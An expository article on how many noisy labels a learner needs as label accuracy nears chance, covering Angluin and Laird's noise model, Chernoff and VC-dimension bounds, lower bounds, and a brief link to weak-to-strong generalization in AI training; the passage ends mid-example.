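# How many examples are needed to learn from labels that are barely better than chance

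## What is random classification noise, and what must the learner achieve?

Random classification noise is a mathematical model of mistakes in training data. It applies when a learner must work out a rule from examples labeled with one of two possible answers, such as yes or no. Every answer has the same probability of being wrong, whatever the example, and each mistake happens independently. Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced the model in *Learning From Noisy Examples* and asked how many such examples a learner needs. The number grows without limit as the answers approach coin flips, roughly as the inverse square of the difference between their accuracy and 50%. The question has gained new interest because AI researchers now train capable models on answers from less capable ones, and some of those answers may be only slightly better than guesses.

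### Learning when every label is correct

Angluin and Laird explain the learner's goal with the example of a new customs official who wants to recognize smugglers on sight. During training, the official notes a few visible attributes of each arriving traveler, such as hairstyle and nervousness, and then learns from a full search whether that traveler is a smuggler. After seeing enough travelers, the official settles on a rule.

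In learning theory, the traveler's attributes are the *input* and the search result is the *label*. Travelers arrive at random from a distribution D that the official does not know. A *correct rule* separates smugglers from everyone else without exception. It belongs to a *class* of candidate rules that the official knows in advance, such as all rules of the form "stop anyone who shows every trait on this list". The *true error* of the official's final rule is the probability that it disagrees with the correct rule about the next traveler from D.

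The official can't expect a rule with zero true error, because some kinds of traveler are so rare that none may appear during training. The official therefore accepts a small true error, up to a tolerance ε. The training period may also be so unrepresentative that the official learns a bad rule, and δ is the largest probability of this that the official will accept. Angluin and Laird pick ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, so the official wants to be 98 percent sure of ending up with a rule that is right about at least 80 percent of travelers. A learner that can meet such targets for every correct rule in the class and every distribution D does *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The number of labeled examples it needs is the *sample complexity*.

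The tolerance ε is a fraction of all travelers, so a rule can meet it while missing every smuggler if smugglers are rare. If one traveler in a hundred is a smuggler, the rule "stop nobody" has a true error of 0.01, well below a tolerance of ε = 0.2. Learning to detect a rare case therefore requires setting ε well below its frequency.

The criterion goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant used one parameter, h, and limited both the error and the probability of failure to 1/h, but remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. He also required the learner's running time to be at most polynomial in h and the size of the problem.

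With correct labels, a learner can handle any finite class of N rules by collecting m examples and choosing any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule with true error above ε agrees with a random example with probability less than 1−ε, and with all m examples with probability less than (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Taking m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) makes this probability less than δ/N for each bad rule. Since there are fewer than N bad rules, the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is below δ.

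If the official tracks ten yes-or-no traits, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists, and the formula gives 55 travelers. With twenty traits, the class is about a thousand times larger, and the formula gives 89. The formula depends only on the logarithm of the class size, so a large class requires fewer travelers than its size might suggest.

### Measuring the size of a class

Counting rules doesn't help when the class is infinite, as many ordinary classes are. For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, and each rule answers yes inside some interval and no outside it. There are infinitely many intervals, but the class is still simple. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension captures this simplicity by considering the ways the rules can label a small set of inputs.

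A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible assignment of yes and no to those inputs. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* uses intervals as its first example. Given two points on a line, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither, so intervals shatter the pair. Given three points, no interval can produce yes, no, yes from left to right, because an interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one. So intervals have d = 2.

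For a finite class, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, because shattering d inputs takes 2^d different rules. For the official with ten traits, d is at most 10.

In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that a finite d is the essential condition for learning a class under every distribution. The value of d also largely determines how many examples are needed. When all labels are correct, order (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples are enough. In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved that every learner needs at least order (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d/ε, which is smaller only by a logarithmic factor. The noise-free baseline is therefore close to d/ε, so halving the tolerated error roughly doubles the number of examples.

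### Adding the noise

Some searches now give the wrong result, because an inspector overlooks a stash or someone has hidden contraband in an innocent traveler's bag. Angluin and Laird model this with the Classification Noise Process. A traveler arrives from D as before, and then a biased coin determines whether the official hears the correct label, with probability 1−η, or the opposite label, with probability η. The number η is the *noise rate*.

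Each label is flipped with the same probability, independently of the others, and the attributes are never corrupted. Angluin and Laird point out that this excludes some familiar kinds of corruption, such as a bad transmission line that garbles the attributes along with the label. Their model suits a setting where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, unreliable one labels them.

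The simple method from the noise-free case fails because one wrong label can leave no rule in the class that agrees with all the examples. Other methods still return a rule, but it can be wrong. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes this problem for rules that are lists of traits. The standard algorithm starts with every trait on the list and removes any trait that a known smuggler lacks. If a search wrongly marks one calm, innocent traveler as a smuggler, the algorithm permanently removes "nervous" from the list. To cope with noise, a learner has to base its decisions on many examples.

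The learner trains on noisy labels, but its goal is still to match the correct rule, and its true error is the rate at which it disagrees with that rule, as Diochnos (2026) stresses in the survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. Near chance, this true error can be very different from the rate at which the learner disagrees with the noisy labels. At η = 0.49, a learner that had found the correct rule exactly would match only 51 percent of the labels, so it would look almost no better than guessing to anyone grading it against them. The learner can also become more accurate than the labels it trains on. Given enough labels that are right 51 percent of the time, it can in principle produce a rule that is right 99 percent of the time.

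### Why one half is the boundary

At η = 1/2, the label is a fair coin toss for both smugglers and innocents. Every rule in the class would then generate data with the same distribution, so no amount of data or computing time can help the learner identify the correct one.

Labels that are wrong more than half the time still carry information. Labels that are wrong about the correct rule 70 percent of the time are the same as labels that are wrong about the *opposite* rule 30 percent of the time, where the opposite rule calls every smuggler innocent and every innocent a smuggler. A learner that assumes η is below one half will therefore favor the opposite rule. Sometimes the learner could in principle detect the problem from the class of possible rules. For example, if it knows the correct rule is an interval, the opposite rule is everything outside that interval, which is not itself an interval.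 Angluin and Laird mention this possibility for classes that lack the opposite rules, but choose not to pursue it. They instead assume η < 1/2, which requires outside knowledge that the labeler is right more often than it is wrong.

Learning is possible when the noise rate is between these cases but just below one half. It takes many examples and a long running time, though, so the usual definition of efficiency has to change. Without noise, an efficient learner's running time grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. No learner could meet this limit at every noise rate below one half, because the labels carry less information as η rises. Angluin and Laird therefore let the running time also grow polynomially in 1/(1−2η_b), where η_b is an upper bound on the noise rate that is below one half and known to the learner. (They also show that the learner can estimate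 such a bound from the noisy data.) This quantity is about 1.1 and hardly matters when η_b is 5 percent, but it is 50 when η_b is 49 percent.

This requirement is loose, since any fixed power of 1/(1−2η_b) counts as polynomial. At 49 percent noise, the number of examples is multiplied by about 50 if it grows with the first power, 2,500 with the square, and 125,000 with the cube. All three would qualify as efficient, but whether labels this poor are useful in practice depends on the power.

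### Weak supervisors and strong students

The labeler can be an AI model instead of a customs inspector, and the learner can be another AI model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small language model on correct answers to make a *weak supervisor*, and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the *strong student*, on those labels alone. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers.

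The experiment stood in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The students consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 model trained on correct answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) calls the remaining gap persistent.

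The setting closely matches the customs official's problem. The questions are the inputs, the correct answers correspond to the correct rule, and the supervisor's answers are the noisy labels. The student is graded against the correct answers. Burns and colleagues converted their language tasks to two-way questions with roughly balanced answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

If a supervisor is right with probability a, the noise rate η is 1−a. The supervisor's *advantage* is 1−2η, which equals 2a−1. It ranges from 1 for a perfect supervisor to 0 for one that guesses by coin flip.

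| Supervisor's accuracy | Noise rate η | Advantage 1−2η | 1/(1−2η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 51% | 0.49 | 0.02 | 50 |

The third column can be understood by considering a supervisor that knows the answers to some questions and tosses a fair coin for the rest, without revealing which are which. If it knows half the answers, it gets those right plus half of the remainder, for an accuracy of 75 percent. A supervisor with 51 percent accuracy behaves as if it knew the answers to 2 questions in 100 and tossed a coin for the other 98. Raising accuracy from 51 to 55 percent is equivalent to knowing five times as many answers, 10 in 100 instead of 2.

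All of this assumes that the supervisor's errors are random flips. Theorists also study harsher kinds of noise. In input-dependent noise, the probability of a flip varies from one input to the next, as it would if some travelers were harder to judge than others. In malicious noise, a kind of adversarial noise, an opponent may replace a fraction of the examples with whatever inputs and labels do the most damage. Diochnos gives a proof that no learner can guarantee a true error below ε once that fraction reaches ε/(1+ε), which is one sixth for the customs official.

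A supervisor's errors can be very different from random flips. Suppose one traveler in a hundred is a smuggler and an inspector declares everyone innocent. The inspector is right 99 percent of the time, so the formula gives an advantage of 0.98. Yet the labels contain no information about who the smugglers are, because every error falls on a smuggler. Real weak models are presumably not that bad, but Burns and colleagues describe their supervisors' errors as dependent on the input and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

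When labels are flipped at random, a supervisor's accuracy fully describes it, but this is not true in general. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students that learn linearly from numerical labels. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent, and therefore copy, the supervisors' largest errors.

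## How many noisy examples are enough?

With noisy labels, the customs official can't discard a rule for conflicting with one traveler's label, because even the correct rule conflicts with many. Angluin and Laird therefore have the learner pick the rule that conflicts with the fewest labels, a method called *disagreement minimization*. It succeeds if the sample is large enough that every bad rule, meaning one with true error ε or more, conflicts with more labels than the correct rule does. The required sample size depends on how often the correct rule and bad rules conflict with noisy labels on average.

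### What noise does to the disagreement rate

Suppose a rule has true error e, so it is wrong about a fraction e of travelers. It can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability e(1−η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1−e)η. Adding these gives the rule's disagreement rate:

e(1−η) + (1−e)η = η + (1−2η)e

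The correct rule has e = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at exactly the noise rate. Any other rule disagrees more often by (1−2η)e, which is called its *excess noisy error*.

For example, suppose 40 percent of labels are wrong and a rule is wrong about 10 percent of travelers. The rule disagrees with correct labels on 6 percent of travelers (60 percent of the 10 percent it gets wrong) and with wrong labels on 36 percent (40 percent of the 90 percent it gets right). In total, it disagrees with 42 percent of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 40 percent. The next table gives the disagreement rate for several rules and noise rates.

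| True error of the rule | η = 0 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 40% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 30% | 42% | 49.2% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 35% | 44% | 49.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |

The rules are in the same order in every column because noise below one half never changes their ranking, though it shrinks all the gaps between them by the factor 1−2η. Diochnos points out that this is true even when the class doesn't contain the correct rule, because the identity applies to each rule separately. The best available rule still has the lowest expected disagreement. But the identity requires the same noise rate for every traveler. If some travelers are harder to label than others, a wrong rule can disagree with the labels less often than the correct one.

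The shrinking also makes it hard to measure how good a rule is. Someone who knows η can recover a rule's true error by subtracting η from its disagreement rate and dividing by 1−2η. At η = 0.49, that division multiplies any error in the measured disagreement rate by 50. If the official knows the disagreement rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, she knows the true error only to within five points.

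### From the gap to a sample size

Angluin and Laird's theorem applies to a class of N rules that includes the correct one. They note that Shackelford and Volper discovered the theorem independently. The proof has three steps.

First, the correct rule has an expected disagreement rate of η, and every bad rule has a rate of at least η + s, so the gap is at least s = ε(1−2η). Suppose that, on the official's actual sample, the correct rule's disagreement rate stays below η + s/2, halfway between η and η + s, and every bad rule's rate stays above it. Then the rule with the fewest disagreements can't be bad. It may not be the correct rule, because another rule with a true error below ε might match more labels by luck. The official can accept such a rule, since its error is within the tolerance.

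The second step uses Hoeffding's inequality (1963) to limit the chance that one rule ends up on the wrong side of the midpoint. If an event has probability p, the chance that its observed frequency in m independent trials exceeds p by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²), and the same limit applies to falling short by t or more. (Here exp(x) means 2.718… raised to the power x, since e already stands for true error.) A rule's observed frequency must be off by at least s/2 to reach the midpoint, so the chance of this is at most exp(−ms²/2).

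The third step covers all the rules together. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. Angluin and Laird make the sample large enough that each rule's chance of straying is at most δ/(2N). There are at most N−1 bad rules, so together they contribute less than δ/2, and the correct rule contributes at most another δ/2. The total is below δ, as the official wanted. Solving exp(−ms²/2) ≤ δ/(2N) for m gives

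m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²)

The official doesn't know η, so the theorem uses the upper bound η_b in its place:

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1−2η_b)²)

This is safe because a higher noise rate always gives a larger m. The official needs η_b only to decide when to stop collecting examples, because counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the noise rate. But a loose bound can make m much larger. If 40 percent of labels are wrong and the official knows only that at most 49 percent are, the formula gives 100 times as many travelers as it would with the exact rate.

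The gap s is squared in the formula because random fluctuations grow only as the square root of the sample size. In a sample of m labels, a bad rule is expected to disagree with at least sm more labels than the correct rule does, while the random fluctuation in each rule's count of disagreements is on the order of √m. The difference stands out once sm is several times √m, which requires m to be a large enough multiple of 1/s². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of labels needed.

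At η = 0.49, for instance, a rule with a true error of 0.1 disagrees with the labels only 0.2 percentage points more often than a perfect rule does. In 10,000 labels, that is 20 extra disagreements, while each rule's count typically fluctuates by about 50. In a million labels, it is 2,000 extra disagreements against a fluctuation of about 500, because a hundredfold increase in labels multiplies the extra disagreements by 100 but the fluctuation by only 10.

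### Why ε² can become ε

Angluin and Laird's formula divides by the square of ε as well as the square of the advantage. The noise-free bound, (1/ε) ln(N/δ), divides only by ε, so their formula gives a much larger sample than necessary even when the labels are perfect. Angluin and Laird acknowledge in their paper that Philip Laird had found a better bound, which depends on 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Laird's book *Learning from good and bad data* (1988) covers the subject at length.

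The waste comes from treating each rule's disagreements separately. Suppose the official compares the correct rule with one bad rule. If both rules give the same answer about a traveler, a wrong label affects both counts equally, so it can't change which rule has fewer disagreements. The comparison depends only on the travelers on whom the rules differ, who are a fraction e of the total.

For example, with 10,000 travelers and a noise rate of 0.4, the correct rule disagrees with about 4,000 labels, and a bad rule with a true error of 0.1 disagrees with about 4,200. Each count typically varies by about 49, so if the two counts varied independently, the difference of 200 would typically vary by about 70. But the rules differ on only about 1,000 travelers, where roughly 600 labels match the correct rule and 400 match the bad one, so the difference varies by only about 32. The reduction is larger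 for a bad rule with a true error of 0.01, where the difference varies by about 10, compared with 69 if the counts were independent.

This observation leads to a better bound. Suppose the sample contains k travelers on whom the two rules differ. Each of their labels matches the correct rule if the label is right and the bad rule otherwise. So the bad rule can match at least as many labels as the correct one only if at least half of the k labels are wrong.

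Consider one particular pattern of right and wrong labels, with j wrong labels, where j is at least k/2. Its probability is η^j (1−η)^(k−j). Since η is smaller than 1−η, this is at most (η(1−η))^(k/2). There are no more than 2^k patterns, so the chance that at least half the labels are wrong is at most

2^k (η(1−η))^(k/2) = q^k, where q = 2√(η(1−η))

The value of k is also random. Each traveler in the sample has probability e of being one on whom the rules differ, which multiplies the bound by q. Otherwise the traveler leaves the bound unchanged. The average factor for each traveler is therefore (1−e) + eq, or 1 − e(1−q). Since the travelers are independent, the bad rule's chance of doing at least as well as the correct rule on m travelers is at most

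(1 − e(1−q))^m ≤ exp(−εm(1−q))

Bounds of this type, which limit a failure probability by a product with one factor per example, are Chernoff bounds. There are fewer than N bad rules, so the union bound gives a total failure probability below δ when

m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1−η))))

With perfect labels, q = 0, and the formula and its proof reduce to the noise-free versions. A single traveler on whom the rules differ is then enough to eliminate the bad rule. With noise, each such traveler only multiplies the upper bound on the bad rule's chance of survival by q, which is 0.87 at η = 0.25, 0.98 at η = 0.4 and 0.9998 at η = 0.49. Near chance, it takes thousands of these travelers to eliminate a bad rule with any confidence.

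A simpler version of the formula shows the inverse-square law more clearly. Since 4η(1−η) = 1 − (1−2η)², the factor q equals √(1 − (1−2η)²). The square root of 1−x is never more than 1 − x/2, so 1−q is at least (1−2η)²/2. It is therefore enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(N/δ) / (ε(1−2η)²)

This is twice the exact formula's value when there is no noise, but the two are almost identical near chance. The official can again substitute η_b for η in either version.

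The improvement from ε² to ε depends on the class containing the correct rule. Otherwise, the official has to compare each bad rule with the best one available, which also makes mistakes. The two rules might differ on a large share of travelers, each being right about some of them, even if their true errors are only slightly different. The fluctuations can then be as large as in the original argument. Hoeffding's inequality still works because the ranking of rules and the gaps between them follow the same identity, so Angluin and Laird's sample size is enough to find a rule whose true error is within ε of the best in the class.

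### A class of a million rules

Suppose the official tracks twenty traits, so there are N = 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible lists. The official wants to be 95 percent sure of getting a rule that is right about at least 90 percent of travelers, so δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Then ln(2N/δ) is 17.55 and ln(N/δ) is 16.86. The next table gives the sample sizes, rounded up to whole travelers, when the official knows the noise rate exactly.

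| Noise rate η | Angluin and Laird's bound (1/ε²) | Chernoff bound (1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,511 | 169 |
| 0.25 | 14,042 | 1,259 |
| 0.4 | 87,760 | 8,345 |
| 0.49 | 8,775,912 | 842,850 |

According to the Chernoff bound, an official whose labels are wrong 49 percent of the time needs about 5,000 times as many travelers as one with perfect labels. The inverse square of the advantage is 2,500, and the 2 in the simplified formula doubles it.

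The Chernoff bound is about a tenth of Angluin and Laird's at the two higher noise rates, because the two bounds differ by a factor of roughly 1/ε, which is 10 here. The difference is greater when smugglers are rare and ε has to be smaller. If ε = 0.001 and η = 0.49, Angluin and Laird's formula gives about 88 billion travelers and the Chernoff formula gives about 84 million.

The size of the class matters much less than the noise rate. If the official tracks forty traits instead of twenty, the number of rules rises a millionfold, but the Chernoff bound rises by only 82 percent. Reducing the chance of failure from 5 percent to 0.05 percent adds 27 percent. But raising the noise rate from 0.4 to 0.49 multiplies the bound by about 100.

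Each of these figures is a number of examples guaranteed to be enough, whatever the distribution of travelers and whichever rule is correct. An official might succeed with many fewer.

The union bound is one source of slack because it adds the rules' chances of failure as if no two rules ever failed together. Two lists that differ by one rare trait give the same answer about almost every traveler, so they usually fail on the same samples. The calculation also treats every bad rule as though its true error were exactly ε, but many of the million lists have far higher error. Eliminating a rule that is wrong for half of all travelers takes only a fifth as many examples as eliminating one that is wrong for a tenth.

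The Chernoff argument overestimates how many travelers are needed, even when the official has only one bad rule to eliminate. If that rule has a true error of 0.1 and the noise rate is 0.4, the argument gives 1,483 travelers for 95 percent confidence. Approximating the difference in disagreements by a normal distribution gives about 700.

The guarantee also assumes that the official can find the rule with the fewest disagreements. A computer can check a million lists one at a time, but checking every list quickly becomes impractical as the number of traits grows.

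### Classes with infinitely many rules

None of these formulas gives a finite answer when N is infinite, as it is for intervals on a line. But on any given sample, many rules in an infinite class produce the same labels. For example, an interval can contain any run of consecutive points or none, so intervals can label 1,000 points on a line in only 500,501 of the 2^1000 conceivable ways. More generally, a class with VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most m^d + 1 ways. The logarithm of this bound is roughly d ln m, which grows slowly with m.

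The proof can't just replace N with this count, because the sample itself determines which rules are indistinguishable. Standard techniques handle this and, as Diochnos explains, replace ln N with a quantity based on the VC dimension, typically with some extra logarithmic factors. More noise still means more examples are needed, because noise shrinks the gaps between rules by a factor of 1−2η however many rules there are. Angluin and Laird report Laird's result that the classes learnable under random classification noise below one half are exactly those with finite VC dimension, just as with perfect labels.

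Laird's analysis, which gives the better dependence on ε, applies only to finite classes. *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) describes a way to keep that dependence for infinite classes when the learner knows the distribution of inputs. The learner first makes a finite list of rules, called a *cover*, such that every rule in the class is close to one on the list. It then picks the listed rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

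Suppose, for example, that the rules are intervals, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. The learner can limit its list to intervals whose endpoints are multiples of 0.05. There are 210 of these, plus the empty interval. Rounding both endpoints of any other interval to the nearest multiple moves each by at most 0.025, so the answer changes for at most 5 percent of inputs. The list therefore contains a rule with a true error of at most ε/2, even if it lacks the correct one. The learner then needs enough examples to distinguish that rule from any with a true error of ε or more. The gap between them is at least half as large as it would be if the list contained the correct rule, so the sample grows by a constant factor.

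Gentile and Helmbold cite a theorem by Dudley that limits the size of the smallest cover to a constant times (1/ε) raised to a power proportional to d. The logarithm of this bound is of order d ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks. Replacing ln N with this gives a sample size of order d ln(1/ε) / (ε(1−2η)²), ignoring the dependence on δ.

The customs official has no such knowledge of the distribution. Cesa-Bianchi, Fischer and colleagues (1997), in *Randomized hypotheses and minimum disagreement hypotheses for learning with noise*, removed this requirement. They proved that minimizing disagreements works for any class of VC dimension d with order d/(εΔ²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ = 1/2 − η. Since Δ is half the advantage, this is the same as order

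d / (ε(1−2η)²)

The noise-free baseline is close to d/ε, and noise again multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/(1−2η)². Unlike the formulas for finite classes, this one leaves out constants and logarithms, so the official can't use it to calculate an exact number of travelers. But it does show that, as with finite classes, the sample has to be about 25 times larger if the labels' accuracy falls from 55 to 51 percent, because their advantage over chance is five times smaller. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also used a lower bound by Simon to show that no significantly smaller sample would be enough.

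## Can any learner manage with fewer?

Near chance, every learner, including one that minimizes disagreement, needs a number of labels proportional to 1/(1−2η)². This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time and knows the noise rate and the distribution of inputs exactly. To prove it, we only need a simple problem on which even the best possible strategy needs that many labels.

### Two rules and one rare kind of traveler

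Suppose a fraction ε of travelers carry a violin case. The official knows that everyone else is innocent, and that violin carriers are either all smugglers or all innocent. This leaves two candidate rules, "stop violin carriers" and "stop nobody". Choosing the wrong one gives a true error of ε, which counts as a failure. A third rule doesn't help, because any rule with a true error below ε must treat violin carriers correctly.

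Labels for the other travelers don't help, since they are wrong with probability η under both rules. The label for a violin carrier is "smuggler" with probability 1−η if the carriers are smugglers and η if they are innocent. The official therefore has to distinguish a coin that lands heads with probability η from one that lands heads with probability 1−η. Each violin carrier's label gives her one toss, and a sample of m travelers includes about mε carriers. At η = 0.49, the two coins land heads 49 and 51 percent of the time.

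The strength of the evidence from one label is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two rules. Each violin carrier's label favors one rule by ln((1−η)/η). It favors the correct rule with probability 1−η and the wrong one with probability η, so the average evidence for the correct rule is (1−2η) ln((1−η)/η) per violin carrier and ε times that per traveler.

The official's final decision is also a kind of label. If she is right with probability 1−δ whichever rule is correct, her decision is equivalent to a single label with a noise rate of δ, so it carries average evidence of (1−2δ) ln((1−δ)/δ). Someone who sees only her decision can't have more evidence, on average, than someone who sees the whole sample behind it. Therefore

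mε(1−2η) ln((1−η)/η) ≥ (1−2δ) ln((1−δ)/δ)

and, solving for m,

m ≥ (1−2δ) ln((1−δ)/δ) / (ε(1−2η) ln((1−η)/η))

The advantage enters this formula twice. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by only a fraction 1−2η, so most of the evidence cancels out. Each label also provides little evidence, because ln((1−η)/η) is close to 2(1−2η) when η is near one half. The sample size must therefore be at least of order ln(1/δ)/(ε(1−2η)²).

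Gentile and Helmbold derived the same inequality using entropy. They credit the first bound of this kind to Aslam and Decatur's *On the sample complexity of noise-tolerant learning* (1996). It applies to almost every class because it requires only two rules that agree on one input and differ on another. A learner that has to succeed under every distribution must also succeed when the second input has probability ε and the first has probability 1 − ε.

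The next table compares this minimum with the number of travelers that the Chernoff bound guarantees is enough for the same two rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Noise rate η | Minimum for any learner | Enough for disagreement minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49 | 224 |
| 0.4 | 327 | 1,483 |
| 0.45 | 1,321 | 5,977 |
| 0.49 | 33,121 | 149,772 |

The two columns differ by a factor of about 4.5 at every noise rate, so only the constant is uncertain. When η = 0.49, a normal approximation gives a true requirement of about 68,000 examples.

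The minimum falls to zero as the noise disappears, because one correct label for a violin carrier is then enough to answer the question. But the official must still meet a violin carrier, and if none appears, she can only guess. This sets a separate minimum, which is 22 travelers when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

### Many rare kinds of traveler

The violin problem involves a single yes-or-no question, so its bound doesn't depend on the size of the class. A larger class can require the official to answer many such questions at once.

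Suppose there are 20 kinds of unusual luggage, and 1 percent of travelers carry each kind. The other 80 percent have ordinary luggage and are innocent. Any combination of the 20 kinds could be the smugglers' choice, so the class shatters them. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the official can be wrong about at most five of the 20 kinds.

If someone picks the smugglers' luggage by tossing 20 fair coins, the official learns nothing about violin carriers from the labels of surfboard carriers. Her best strategy is a separate majority vote for each kind of luggage. At η = 0.49, a sample of 10,000 travelers gives her about 100 labels per kind, and a majority vote of 100 labels is right 58 percent of the time. With 100,000 travelers, she has about 1,000 labels per kind and gets about 74 percent of the kinds right. To average 75 percent, she needs about 1,140 labels per kind, or 114,000 travelers. No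 strategy can do better on average over the coin tosses, so none can do better for every possible combination of luggage.

In general, each of the d kinds requires a number of labels of order 1/(1−2η)², while only a fraction of travelers of order ε have any of the luggage in question. The sample therefore has to be at least of order

d / (ε(1−2η)²)

Simon (1993) proved this part of the bound in *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts*, for a more general setting where rules assign each input a probability of yes instead of a fixed answer. Random flips are the special case in which that probability is always η or 1−η. Simon's bound is of order (d(γ)−1)/(εγ²), where γ is a margin and d(γ) is a counterpart of the VC dimension for rules whose probabilities differ by that margin. Under random flips, the relevant margin is about half the advantage, so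 the bound becomes the formula above.

Together, the two arguments show that every learner needs at least order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1−2η)²)

examples. This matches the upper bound for disagreement minimization up to logarithmic factors.

Some recent papers state the upper bound with only the first power of the advantage. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026), for example, gives a sample size of order d/(ε(1−2η)), ignoring logarithms, where ε is the excess noisy error. To guarantee a true error of ε, a learner has to reduce the excess noisy error to ε(1−2η). Substituting this for ε in the formula gives d/(ε(1−2η)²), so the dependence on the advantage is still squared.

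### A class that reaches the bound

For some classes, learners can match the lower bound up to a constant, with no logarithmic factors. Aslam and Decatur showed this for symmetric Boolean functions, which depend only on how many traits a traveler shows. With ten traits, there are 11 possible counts, from 0 to 10, so the VC dimension is 11.

A simple calculation shows why the logarithms are unnecessary, at least for the average true error. The official sorts travelers by their number of traits and takes a majority vote for each count. Let p be the probability that a traveler has a particular count. By the same Chernoff argument as for two rules, the vote for that count fails with probability at most exp(−mp(1−q)), where q = 2√(η(1−η)). A failed vote adds p to the true error, so the count adds at most p·exp(−mp(1−q)) to the average true error.

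This contribution is small for common counts, because the official has many labels for them. It is also small for very rare counts, because mistakes about them hardly matter. Its largest possible value is 1/(2.718·m(1−q)), when p = 1/(m(1−q)). Adding up the d counts gives an average true error of at most d/(2.718·m(1−q)). The official can therefore keep the average below ε with about

0.74 d / (ε(1−2η)²)

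travelers. For ten traits, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.49, this is about 202,000.

### How much information a noisy label carries

The inverse-square law also follows from counting bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A coin that lands heads with probability η has an entropy of

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1−η) log₂(1−η)

bits, which measures how unpredictable its tosses are. A noisy label can convey at most one bit in total, but H(η) of this is the randomness of the flip itself. At most 1−H(η) bits are left for information about the correct answer. Near chance, this is close to (1−2η)²/(2 ln 2).

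| Supervisor's accuracy | Noise rate η | Bits per label, at most | Labels per bit, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.0072 | 138 |
| 51% | 0.49 | 0.00029 | 3,466 |

Labels that together carry one bit of information are not enough to answer a yes-or-no question reliably. If each label is 51 percent accurate, a majority vote needs about 6,800 labels to be right 95 percent of the time.

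Gentile and Helmbold turned these figures into a lower bound by comparing the information a learner must acquire with the information in its sample. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (Arunachalam and de Wolf, 2016) contains a similar argument for correct labels, which is easy to adapt to the 20 kinds of luggage. The official starts without 20 bits, one for each kind. She doesn't need all of them, since guessing would get half the kinds right and she is allowed to be wrong about a quarter. The paper's formula for the minimum, (1−δ)(1−H(1/4))d − H(δ), gives 3.3 bits when d = 20 and δ = 0.05.

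A sample of m travelers carries at most m times as much information as one traveler. Only one traveler in five has unusual luggage, so at η = 0.49 the average traveler provides at most 0.2 × 0.00029, or about 0.000058 bits. The official therefore needs at least 57,000 travelers to get 3.3 bits. This is half the figure from the majority votes, but it applies to any strategy the official uses.

The same shrinkage affects labels that would carry less than one bit even if they were correct. Suppose the official's existing data imply that the next traveler is a smuggler with probability 1/2 + b. The noisy label is then "smuggler" with probability 1/2 + b(1−2η), so noise multiplies the deviation from 1/2 by the advantage. For small deviations, information is proportional to the square of the deviation.

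Information theorists call a process that flips each bit with a fixed probability η a *binary symmetric channel*. For this channel, the strong data-processing inequality shows that the noisy label always carries at most (1−2η)² times as much information about the correct rule as the original label. At η = 0.49, at least 99.96 percent of the information is lost.

### When noise costs even more

The loss can be larger than the inequality requires. Suppose travellers arrive at the airport evenly throughout the day, but all smugglers pass through in the same six-minute window each day, and the official has to find out which of the 240 windows it is. If the labels are correct, one smuggler identifies the window, which gives the official almost 8 bits of information.

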